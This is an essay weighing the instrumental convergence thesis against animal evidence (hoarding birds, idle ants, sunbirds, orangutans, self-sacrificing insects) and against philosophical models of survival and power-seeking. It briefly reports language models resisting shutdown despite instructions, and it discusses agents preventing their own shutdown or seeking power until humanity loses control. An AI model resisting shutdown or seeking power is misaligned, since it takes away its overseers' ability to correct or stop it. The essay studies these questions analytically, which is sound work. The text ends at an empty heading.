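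(*h* − *t*) × *v* > *c*

Suppose *v* is 10 and *c* is 2. If all 20 birds in the flock are equally likely to find the item, *h* and *t* are equal, and the hoarder loses 2 however hard the winter is. If the hoarder remembers the place well enough that *h* is 0.5 and *t* is only 0.02, it gains 0.48 × 10 = 4.8 and loses 2, for a net gain of 2.8. Honeybees have less of a problem with theft because they keep their honey in one place and sting intruders.

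Hoarders also adjust how much they store. A field experiment, *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)* (2003), tested three earlier theoretical predictions, and all three held. The birds stored more as conditions got worse. Subordinate birds stored faster than dominant ones, presumably because a dominant bird can push others off food in winter. Dominant birds increased their storing by a larger proportion when conditions worsened. This is good evidence for the conditional reading, since the drive to store grew stronger as stores became more useful.

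The evidence from squirrels is less clear. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* reports that Eurasian red squirrels keep hoarding even in years when seeds are plentiful. This may be preparation for scarcity rather than a drive with no upper limit, since trees that produce a huge crop one year may produce very little the next. The stores seem to help. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels that recovered many seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season, although healthier squirrels may simply be better at finding their stores.

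### Animals that stop when they are full

Many animals spend little of their active time looking for food. Biologists often assumed that the animals needed the rest for other important activities. Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, offered a simpler explanation. An animal may feed the way a thermostat heats a room, starting to forage when it feels hungry and stopping when it feels full, without working out the best use of its time.

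Herbers modelled foraging as a Markov chain, in which an animal switches between states with fixed probabilities. Suppose a version has only two states, hungry and full, and the animal forages when hungry and is idle when full. In any hour, a hungry animal has a 0.5 probability of filling up, and a full one has a 0.1 probability of becoming hungry again. In the long run, the animal has to switch equally often in both directions. If it forages for a share *f* of the time, then 0.5 × *f* = 0.1 × (1 − *f*), so *f* is one sixth and the animal is idle for the other five sixths. Herbers found that for many combinations of activity and food supply, the model animals spent less than half their time looking for food.

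The National Wildlife Federation's article *Life in the Slow Lane* quotes Herbers's definition of laziness as "the lack of functional significance for idle periods". The model shows that idleness could arise without any function, but it doesn't rule out that a particular idle animal is saving energy or hiding from something.

*When carnivores are “full and lazy”* (Jeschke, 2007) examines what makes predators full. Most animals take longer to digest a meal than to catch and eat it. For example, a predator that needs 2 hours to attack and eat its prey and 10 hours to digest it can eat at most once every 10 hours, which leaves 8 hours in each cycle to find the next meal. If prey is so scarce that the search takes 8 hours or more, the predator has no spare time. If the search takes 1 hour, it has 7 spare hours in which more hunting would gain it nothing, because its gut is still full.

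To see how often predators get enough to eat, Jeschke compared how much prey 16 species of birds and mammals killed in the wild with how much they needed. Averaged across species, the animals met their needs in 88 per cent of cases, and in 61 per cent they killed over 10 per cent more than they needed. Wolves fell short in 1 of 38 cases, and Arctic skuas, which are seabirds, fell short in 2 of 2. Jeschke left out studies that had estimated kills from the animals' needs, since those would have made the comparison circular. But predators don't always eat everything they kill, and scavengers take some of it, so a high kill rate doesn't prove that the hunter was full.

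Jeschke quotes a 1986 study by Van Orsdol in Uganda, in which a lion pride surrounded by very abundant prey ate only slightly more than a pride with less prey.

Jeschke uses an idea from the American biologist E. O. Wilson to explain why predators have not evolved to digest faster. Wilson proposed that animals' use of time and energy evolves to fit the hardest periods they face. A large gut takes a lot of energy to maintain and is of little use when food is scarce. Many vertebrates can enlarge their guts by 20 to 40 per cent within days, but their food supply often varies by much more than that.

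The student magazine BlueSci (2011) describes research on 38 fish species that could process two to three times as much food as they ate on an average day. This spare capacity is useful to an animal whose meals come unpredictably. The supply of prey probably limits how much these fish eat more often than digestion does.

Jeschke also noted that Wilson's principle leaves out fat and stored food. A full animal may still benefit from another kill if it can put on fat or hide the meat where other animals won't steal it.

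### Ants that do nothing

In most social insects, half or more of the workers are inactive at any one time. Idle ants are harder to explain than a lion resting after a full meal, because an ant colony can store extra food or turn it into more young. If the colony is the agent, it seems to leave much of its labour unused.

The usual explanation is that idle workers are a reserve for emergencies. In *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) tested this on 20 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant from the mountains of Arizona. They painted each of the 1,307 workers with its own combination of colours and filmed every colony for five minutes on three consecutive days. On average, workers spent 17 per cent of the time on tasks such as foraging and caring for the young, and 61 per cent standing still. The researchers then removed a fifth of each colony's workers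 and filmed the rest one and two weeks later.

| Workers taken out | Colonies | What the remaining workers did |
|---|---|---|
| The most active fifth | 5 | Were as active within a week as the whole colony had been before |
| The most inactive fifth | 9 | Spent less time inactive, and still did after two weeks |
| A random fifth | 6 | Showed no significant change on average |

The most active workers had spent 42 per cent of their time on tasks, compared with a colony average of about 18 per cent. If the other ants' activity had not changed, the average would have fallen to (0.18 − 0.2 × 0.42) ÷ 0.8, or 12 per cent. Ants that had previously stood still or wandered around the nest without a task made up most of the difference. The lack of a significant drop in activity is weak evidence by itself because there were only five colonies, but the change in which ants were working is more convincing.

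The colonies did not replace the idle workers that the researchers removed. Charbonneau and colleagues infer that a colony has some way of maintaining the amount of work it does, but not the size of its reserve. Earlier experiments on honeybees, bumblebees and wasps had failed to find a reserve. When researchers removed active workers or increased the workload, either the colony didn't adjust or workers that were already fairly active did more.

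Khajehnejad, García and Meyer (2023), in *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles*, argue that the idleness may have no function at all. In their model, each worker divides its effort between two tasks and doing nothing. All workers share the benefits of a task, but only those that do it bear the burden, and workers tend to copy others that are doing well. Under some conditions a group of idle workers appears, and some of them start working if the colony loses active ones. The model therefore predicts the main result of the removal experiment without treating the idle ants as an evolved reserve. Khajehnejad and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has measured whether a reserve is worth the food it takes to raise and maintain it.

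The experiment doesn't show whether the idle ants are a reserve or a by-product. A reserve would be a resource that the colony keeps for hard times, as honeybees keep honey. But if the idle ants are a by-product, the colony may be missing food it could have gathered, which would count against the idea that agents reliably collect whatever is useful to them.

### When a patch of flowers is worth defending

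An animal can also secure food by keeping other animals away from it. As a territory grows, the benefit eventually levels off because the owner can only eat so much, but the effort of patrolling keeps rising. In 1975 the American biologists Frank Gill and Larry Wolf worked out when defending a territory benefits the golden-winged sunbird, a 15-gram Kenyan bird that lives mostly on nectar. The birds were not breeding at the time, so Gill and Wolf did not have to account for attracting mates.

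College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of teaching notes, goes through their figures:

1. A sunbird needs about 13 kilocalories a day. A microlitre of nectar contains about 0.0007 kilocalories, so if each flower holds 1 microlitre, the bird has to visit about 18,600 flowers. At 1.5 seconds per flower, this takes 7.74 hours of a ten-hour active day.
2. Doubling the nectar in each flower halves the time. The bird needs 3.87 hours at 2 microlitres and 2.58 hours at 3.
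3. Foraging uses about 1.0 kilocalorie an hour and sitting uses 0.4, so a bird that sits instead of foraging saves 0.6 kilocalories an hour.
4. Chasing rivals uses 3.0 kilocalories an hour, which is 2.6 more than sitting.

If flowers hold 2 microlitres of nectar when every bird can use them and 3 when one bird keeps the others away, defending them saves the owner 1.29 hours of foraging, or 0.77 kilocalories. That is enough energy for 0.77 ÷ 2.6 = 0.3 hours of chasing, or 18 minutes a day. The result is very different for other amounts of nectar.

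| Nectar per flower without defence (microlitres) | With defence (microlitres) | Foraging time saved per day | Most chasing that pays per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 hour 17 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes |

Gill and Wolf found that sunbirds spent about 17 minutes a day defending a typical territory. Defence is therefore well worth it when nectar is scarce, roughly breaks even in the second row, and wastes energy when nectar is plentiful. It also isn't worthwhile when nectar is extremely scarce. Below about 0.8 microlitres per flower, a sunbird could not meet its needs even if it owned the flowers and fed for all ten hours.

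Later observations fit this pattern. Gill and Wolf reported in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979) that males with territories lost only 8 per cent of their potential nectar to other birds, while males without territories lost at least 36 per cent. In the dry summer of 1973, when flowers were scarce, some sunbirds defended them strongly. In the wetter summer of 1975, the birds mostly didn't defend flowers. They were getting 2.7 microlitres per flower without defence, and defence would have had to raise this to between 4.0 and 5.5 microlitres to be worthwhile, depending on how long it took. Even if no rival had touched the flowers, they would have yielded only about 4.4 microlitres. At the other extreme, territory owners were getting less than 2 microlitres per flower just before they gave up their territories.

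Gill and Wolf estimated the birds' energy use from other birds rather than measuring it, so the exact thresholds may be wrong. But the calculation predicts that sunbirds will defend flowers in some conditions and ignore rivals in others, and this prediction is based on nectar and energy, not on the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Hummingbirds also seem to adjust their territories to what they need. When researchers covered half the flowers in a hummingbird's territory, the bird enlarged it, according to Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers*. But food doesn't always explain territorial behavior. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) cite experiments on two reef fishes whose territories shrank when there were more competitors but did not respond to changes in food. In *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, Armstrong found that energy could not explain why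 breeding males held territories. The territories may instead help them attract females.

### Orangutans and the drive to dominate

Rank is also a resource if it gives an animal first choice of food or mates. In the opinion piece that started the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun cited orangutans, which apparently lack such a drive, as evidence that instrumental subgoals are weak. Nobody else in the discussion addressed the example.

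Male orangutans try to dominate one another, so orangutans are a poor example of animals that don't seek rank. Fully developed males have wide cheek pads, called flanges, and give loud calls that carry far through the forest. Other males often keep their distance from a caller. When two flanged males meet near a fertile female, they may fight, and some have scars or damaged fingers as a result. Their ranges overlap widely, so they mostly compete to keep rivals away from females rather than to defend territory. Some adult males remain smaller and without flanges for years. They usually avoid confronting flanged males but still father some of the young.

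An animal doesn't have to be social to fight for control of a resource. The Holy Cross notes describe poplar aphids, tiny insects whose females compete for places on a leaf. The best place is near the base, and females kick one another over it, sometimes to death. When a researcher removed the female in the best position, another one moved in.

LeCun could reply that these cases support the wider point. Aphids don't work out that a good position on a leaf would be useful, and a male orangutan's aggression is probably a drive that selection built in. If so, we can't infer from either case how strongly an animal would pursue dominance if its only motive was having reasoned that dominance would be useful. But then the orangutan isn't evidence that instrumental subgoals are weak, either.

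A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that rank would bring an orangutan little benefit outside mating. Orangutans mostly eat fruit, which is scattered over a large area. An orangutan that tried to control all the fruit in its range would spend much of the day travelling and seldom find a rival to drive away. A fertile female is a much more concentrated resource, and a male that keeps others away from her may father her next offspring.

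This reply is plausible, but it could explain the absence of dominance in any animal. To test it, a researcher would need figures like those for the sunbirds, such as how much extra fruit a dominant orangutan gets and how much energy it uses to get it.

Even animals that fight regularly for rank or mates tend to limit their effort and risk. Red deer stags defend breeding areas, but rivals first roar at each other and then walk side by side. A stag that is likely to lose has more to gain by leaving, so the two lock antlers only if neither gives way, usually because they are evenly matched or one has misjudged the other.

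### Whether the limit is in the goal or the body

None of these animals gathers resources without limit. The lion stops when its gut is full, the sunbird stops chasing when nectar is plentiful, and the stag gives way to a stronger rival. An animal might stop because it wants only a certain amount, or because getting and using more would be too difficult. The two can look the same from outside, but if more became easy to get and use, an animal that wants only a certain amount should still stop at the same point.

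Honeybee workers seem to have no built-in limit on how much honey they store, probably because the size of the nest cavity used to stop them. A wild colony has nowhere to put more honey once the comb in its cavity is full. When beekeepers add boxes, the colony can store far more than it needs for the winter. A large store can also help a colony that is able to swarm, because it can support the production of new colonies.

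In Herbers's model, an animal's immediate goal is to be full, which limits how much it seeks to eat however much food is available. Natural selection set that limit to suit the animal's body and surroundings, but there is no number of descendants beyond which selection stops favoring more. *The evolution of the control of food intake*, by Illius, Tolkamp and Yearsley, treats eating as a means to inclusive fitness, so the best amount to eat is the one that best serves survival, growth and reproduction over a lifetime. Eating more than that can make an animal slower or expose it to predators.

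In most of these cases, animals acquire resources up to a point that depends on how hard they are to get and on what the animals' bodies can use or store. Where researchers or beekeepers have changed those conditions, as with the willow tits, the hummingbirds and the honeybees, that point has moved. Bostrom expected something close to this of agents with no easy way to gather or use more. A full lion has a limited desire for food at that moment, but it would probably hunt more with a larger gut or a safe place to keep the meat.

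## What the cases mean for the instrumental convergence argument

Most of the organisms in this table have the drive in question for much of their lives but lose or suppress it under particular conditions.

| Case | Drive | What switches it off or weakens it | Who benefits | Did the pattern evolve more than once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees, ants and termites that defend a nest | Self-preservation | An attack on the nest, especially if the worker is sterile or old | Relatives in the nest | Yes, bursting alone arose at least seven times |
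| Infected ants | Staying in the safety of the nest | Fatal illness, in workers but not in queens | Probably nestmates | Unknown |
| Octopus mothers | Hunger | Hormones from the optic glands | Her own eggs, if anyone | Unknown, though at least one species lacks it |
| Male redback spiders | Avoiding a predator | Mating with an adult female | His own offspring | Yes, males that breed once and die arose at least seven times in spiders |
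| Male antechinuses | Eating and resting | Stress hormones in the mating season | His own offspring | Yes, if we count octopuses and spiders that also breed once and die |
| Amoebae that form a stalk | Survival of the cell | Starvation | Relatives that become spores | Separately from the animals above |
| Apes, bees and big cats that meet something new | Exploration | Danger, hunger, adulthood or a steady food supply | The animal itself, or its colony | Probably |
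| Birds, squirrels and bees that store food | Resource seeking | Plentiful food, theft or lack of space | The animal itself, or its colony | Yes, in vertebrates and invertebrates |
| Lions that rest and sunbirds that ignore rivals | Resource seeking | A full gut, or nectar too plentiful to be worth defending | The animal itself | Unknown |

Each drive benefits the animal itself, its young or its other relatives, all of which carry copies of the same genes. The cases differ in how closely the drive changes with its usefulness. A termite worker becomes readier to burst as its jaws wear down, and willow tits store more food as conditions get worse. But a male redback somersaults even for a female of a species that won't eat him, and an octopus declines at about the same age whether or not she has mated. The redback and the octopus seem to follow crude rules that worked well enough for their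 ancestors.

Self-destruction in insects occurs mostly in species that live in colonies. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* lists it, along with policing, as a cause of death unique to eusocial species. Popular Science's *Four intense ways insects sacrifice themselves for the good of the colony* adds certain aphids to the ants, termites and bees that do this. If insects lost the drive to survive by accident, solitary species should lose it about as often as colonial ones.

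### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. The second is that it would be rational for most agents to pursue them. Bostrom treated the second claim as following from the first, but Gallow argues that it doesn't. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take a lot of time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

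The sunbirds illustrate the same distinction. Extra nectar would save a sunbird some foraging on almost any day, but chasing rivals away from the flowers saves more energy than it uses only within a certain range of conditions. When a sunbird ignores its rivals, that is therefore evidence about how much energy it takes to secure the nectar, not that the nectar is useless to it.

Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could get resources so easily that it would pursue nearly everything useful. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about its desires. Gallow's answer seems only partly right. An agent can't spend the same time and energy on two things, which matters for most goals, and a more capable agent may need less of both. Honeybees store far more honey when a beekeeper gives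 them more space, so making a resource easier to gather can greatly increase how much an agent gathers.

Sharadin makes a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* about when a goal gives someone a reason to act. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered do not support his alarming conclusion.

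### Drawing desires at random

Gallow asks what agents would pursue if we knew nothing about their goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly assigns a number to how much she wants each way the world could turn out, without favouring any outcome. Gallow then describes a decision and calculates how likely each option is to satisfy her desires best. An option is convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random.

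Suppose death leads to a single outcome, D, while survival lets Sia choose between two others, A and B. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst:

- D, A, B
- D, B, A
- A, B, D
- A, D, B
- B, A, D
- B, D, A

Sia chooses death only if D comes first, which happens in two of the six rankings. If all the rankings are equally likely, she chooses survival with probability 2/3. If survival left her ten outcomes to choose from instead of two, the probability would be 10/11.

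This apparent proof that most agents want to survive depends on Sia being able to choose between A and B. If a coin toss instead decides which of them she gets if she survives, she has to compare D with the average of A and B, and random desires favour death half the time. Gallow proves more generally that, in any one-off decision, random desires are as likely to make one option better than another as the reverse.

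One-off decisions are a poor test of an instrumental goal, though, because a means is useful only if the agent can use it later. When Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards options that give her more choices later. But he uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If she lives, she gets the same choice again.

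Suppose the game lasts at most three rounds. Sia then has four possible plans: stop at once, pull the trigger once and stop, pull it twice and stop, or pull it three times. Three of the four begin with a pull, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she pulls the trigger in the first round with probability 3/4. A person would find this absurd because people want to live. Sia's desires are random, with no built-in preference for living, so "alive after two pulls" is as likely to be her favourite outcome as "alive after none".

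Gallow concludes that whether Sia protects her life depends on the details of her situation. The roulette example supports this, but it is unusual because the safe option leaves her nothing further to decide. Animals that stay alive usually have many more decisions to make, so a bias towards keeping choices open would normally favour survival.

Gallow also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Sia may love or hate an option with one certain outcome, whereas the good and bad parts of a gamble tend to cancel out. So when there are at least three options, a certain one is more likely than a gamble to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. This bias need not favour survival either. Gallow points out that if an agent is new and disruptive, ending its life may leave less to chance than protecting it.

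### How many outcomes death has

The calculation for Sia treated death as one outcome. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption. Thorstad criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning the rewards favour keeping options open. In many such models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most of these assignments favour avoiding it.

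Thorstad, a philosopher, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. One could object that a sensible agent would value the states in Dreamland about equally because they are so alike, but this would mean that the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do in the original argument either.

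In Sia's case, suppose there are two kinds of death and she can choose between them. Survival and death now offer two outcomes each, so the probability that she chooses survival falls from 2/3 to 1/2. With four kinds of death it falls to 1/3.

For many of the animals, death covers more than one outcome. An infected ant can die inside the nest or outside it, and a termite worker can die with its toxins still inside it or smeared over an enemy. Counting death as one outcome and life as many would miss the differences that seem to have driven the evolution of these behaviours.

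### When power can't rank the options

Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set, because any lottery it liked in the smaller set is still available and one of the additional lotteries may be better. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get it.

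This argument applies to survival. Because a living agent can choose to do nothing, it can usually bring about the only lottery over outcomes available to a dead agent, as well as many others. Tarsney acknowledges that this involves some idealisation.

The idealisation that staying alive keeps every option open fails in the clearest cases of self-sacrifice. A termite can't release its poison without bursting, and an amoeba can't become part of the stalk and live. A male redback that avoids the female's fangs gives up the longer mating that being eaten would bring. In each case, dying makes possible an outcome that survivors can't reach. Living and dying therefore each offer lotteries that the other doesn't, and Tarsney's result doesn't determine which the animal should choose.

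Tarsney proves that this problem is general. No measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In the proof, an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of power. It can either rule out one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the other three, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the highest probability of a satisfactory outcome that each kind of power offers.

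| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome is satisfactory except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is satisfactory | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should rule out the outcome it dislikes, while one that is hard to please should raise the chance of the outcome it wants. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is. Animals often face similar trade-offs. For example, staying in a burrow rules out some of the worst outcomes, while going to a rich but exposed feeding ground makes some of the best ones more likely.

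The thesis predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would hinder very few goals, so most agents should want it unless seeking it would set back their goals a lot or they already expect to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many rivals, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power.

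All animals live among many rivals. A stag that gives way to a stronger stag behaves as Tarsney would predict, but we can't infer from this what a stag would do if it could easily defeat every rival at once. The restraint of wild animals is therefore weak evidence about how agents with that much power would behave.

### How strong a drive would have to be

Like Gallow, Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would be useful from Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue them. Arguments for catastrophe need the stronger claim that agents would pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

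Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law, and so would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it. Similarly, showing that power is useful to an agent does not show that the agent would disempower humanity to get it. The agent would also have to care too little about the consequences for people.

The animals provide plenty of evidence for moderate Goal Pursuit, and they show that competing goals can limit a drive. Wild orangutans, for instance, explore much less once they have to find their own food. But most of the limits on resource seeking came from the animals' bodies, their rivals or the effort involved, rather than from anything like the concern for other people that Thorstad describes. An animal held back only by difficulty might seek far more if seeking became easy. The animals therefore support Thorstad's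 point that pursuit comes in degrees more than the reason for expecting it to stay moderate.

### Whether agents protect their goals

Bostrom also expected agents to keep their final goals from changing. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and a small case like the one about survival shows why. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. There are three possible results:

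- She keeps her desires and gets A.
- She keeps her desires and gets B.
- She changes her desires and gets A.

If every ranking of these is equally likely, changing her desires is best in only a third of cases, so she keeps them with probability 2/3. Other decisions can favour a change, but Gallow expects many of them to be biased towards keeping desires too.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rational agents need not preserve their goals. Their argument concerns means-rationality, which requires agents to take suitable means to their goals, but not to choose those goals for good reasons. They say that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. After dropping the goal, the agent is no longer trying to achieve it, so it doesn't matter to the agent that it has stopped taking the means to do so.

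A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. The next day she stops painting because she no longer wants a blue wall. On Southan and colleagues' view, Marian was never irrational. The critic replied that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it.

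Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but they deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it. The dispute is over whether an agent should judge the future by the goals it has now, even for a time when it will no longer have them. In Marian's case, the critic seems to be right that it should. She wants a blue wall, and the wall will stay unfinished whether or not she still cares about it. But some goals are different. Someone who plans to eat cake tomorrow because they enjoy it loses nothing important if their taste for cake disappears overnight.

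The octopus case can't settle this dispute, because she almost certainly doesn't know that her goals are about to change. A fair test would need an animal that expected its goals to change and had something like Marian's button.

### A means that stops serving its end

Self-sacrifice refutes the claim that every agent has an unconditional drive to survive, but it is compatible with agents treating survival as a means to their goals and giving it up when it no longer helps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this second idea precise. Suppose an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it, and cares only about what happens as a result. Under some further assumptions about its preferences, the agent will prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying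 on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects from being shut down.

Thorstad adds that an agent may have many final goals, and survival can help with one of them without helping with all of them taken together. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that some goals require an agent to keep operating for a certain length of time. If somebody shuts such an agent down too early, it achieves less of its goal, whatever random desires would favour. How strongly an agent should protect itself then depends on how long its goal requires it to operate.

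In the male redback and the deep-sea octopus, some form of self-preservation lasted about as long as the animal was useful to its offspring. The redback's narrowed abdomen helps him survive until he has mated twice, and the octopus kept pushing away crabs while she guarded her eggs.

The psychologist Denys de Catanzaro proposed a formula for how strongly an organism should protect itself, which *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* describes. It adds the offspring that the organism can still expect to have to the effect that its staying alive will have on its relatives' future offspring, weighted by relatedness:

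*V* = *own* + sum of (*r* × *effect on relative*)

Suppose a sterile ant's work will lead to 4 more offspring among relatives with a relatedness of 0.5. She has no offspring of her own, so *V* is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and selection favours protecting her life. If she instead has a fatal infection, and staying alive in the nest would spread disease and leave the same relatives with 6 fewer offspring, *V* is 0.5 × (−6) = −3, and selection favours a tendency to leave or die sooner.

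The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real ant. Cases where researchers predicted or caused a change, such as hoarding by willow tits and cooperation by fungi, better support the conditional reading. The redback's wasted somersaults and the zoo orangutans' exploring fit it less well, because they look more like inherited tendencies than means the animals chose to serve their goals.

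### One criterion or many goals

The most serious limit on the animal evidence is that natural selection shaped all animals by the same standard, while Bostrom's thesis is about agents with many different final goals. If de Catanzaro's formula applies to termites, octopuses and spiders alike, they look like agents with the same final goal in different situations, and their shared drives may show only what that goal requires.

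Some differences between species do look like this. Dead nestmates can spread disease, and Pull and colleagues explain why social insects deal with them in different ways. Honeybees forage in flight, so they can drop corpses outside the hive and are unlikely to come across them again. Ants forage on foot around a fixed nest and would keep coming across the bodies, so some kill infected brood and disinfect it before it becomes infectious. Termites eat their dead, because their guts neutralise the pathogens and the bodies provide nitrogen. All these insects benefit from avoiding disease, but the best way to do it depends on how they live.

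Staying alive is also unusually useful for reproduction, so the fact that most animals protect themselves is weak evidence about agents that want something quite different. Gallow quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who imagined a map of all possible minds with everything alive inside a "tiny circle".

No animal apart from humans tries to spread its genes as such. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how selection directs organisms towards fitness through what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. These are mechanisms inside the animal that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. The animal is avoiding a taste, which usually also keeps it alive and able to breed.

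On this view, an animal's final goals are its proximate ones, the things it pursues for their own sake, such as avoiding bitter tastes, filling gaping mouths or keeping a web in repair. These goals vary greatly between species, and animals keep pursuing them even when this no longer helps to spread their genes, as a reed warbler does when it feeds a cuckoo. If this view is right, animals have thousands of different final goals, yet nearly all of these animals protect themselves and look for food.

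This reply makes the goals more varied, but it creates another problem. A spider probably doesn't run from a wasp so that it can go on repairing its web. Selection could have separately given it tendencies to flee and to repair webs, because each helped its ancestors reproduce. Animals with different proximate goals would then share drives because the same process had shaped them all, not because those drives served each of their goals.

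One way to test whether an animal preserves itself only as a means to another goal would be to remove that goal and see whether self-preservation weakens. If an octopus mother ate only to stay alive for her eggs, she should eat less once she stopped caring about them. After Wodinsky removed the optic glands of brooding octopuses, they lost interest in their eggs and ate more, but the glands affect both behaviours, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would remove an animal's interest in its young without directly affecting its appetite or fear.

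The objection therefore largely stands against using animals to show that different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. It is much weaker against using them to show that different situations do. Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and Gallow's method deals only with the goals. Gallow could draw desires at random but knew of no natural way to do the same for the decisions an agent might face. Animals provide a large sample of real situations, and their common criterion helps here because it keeps the ultimate standard of success the same while circumstances vary, which makes it easier to tell whether a drive depends on those circumstances.

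If a termite worker counts as an agent, one that bursts to defend its nest is a counterexample to the claim that all agents share a drive to preserve themselves. It remains a counterexample even if natural selection shaped all animals by the same standard.

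## Whether findings about evolved animals carry over to AI systems

All animals evolved by natural selection, so they can't show directly what a system that never evolved would do. Zador and LeCun thought this difference was decisive. In their 2019 *Scientific American* opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. They wrote that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so people are free to choose an intelligent machine's goals (quoted in *The Selfish Machine*).

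Russell answered with the coffee robot, which needs no survival instinct to protect itself. Natural selection gave animals a fear of death, but something else could lead a system to protect itself. Natural selection doesn't always produce self-preservation either, since it produced termites that burst and male spiders that put themselves on a female's fangs. To predict whether a system will protect itself, we therefore need to know whether staying in operation helps it achieve its goal, not just whether it evolved.

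### Goals that end when the program stops

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a version of Zador and LeCun's view. He argues that evolved creatures carry lasting goals into every situation, while a program's goals are narrow and temporary. A chess program plays to win, but it doesn't resist being switched off one move before checkmate. Boudry accepts that evolution has produced some exceptions to self-preservation, such as the honeybee's sting and the male praying mantis, which he calls well understood.

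Stingless bees that hold on while forceps pull them apart would be a better example of animals that don't protect themselves than honeybees or male Chinese mantises. A honeybee dies because her barbs catch in skin, and male Chinese mantises approach a hungry female cautiously. Calling such cases exceptions is also misleading if Hamilton's rule explains them, because the same rule explains why other animals protect themselves.

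The chess program is weak evidence too. It can only make chess moves and has no information about its power supply, so it would do nothing to prevent being switched off, whatever kind of goal it had. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich similarly note in *The Selfish Machine* that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect developers to build systems that have such a conception, because those systems will be much more powerful.

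Boudry suggests that designers could make a machine's goals conditional, for example by cutting its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. This would work in Russell's toy model, because a robot that disabled the human to avoid shutdown would get no reward.

The hard part is giving a real system that goal. Engineers train a language model and then give it instructions, which it may not follow, rather than writing goals into it directly. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which clear instructions to allow shutdown made language models resist it less but did not stop all of them from resisting.

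### Whether competition will breed selfish machines

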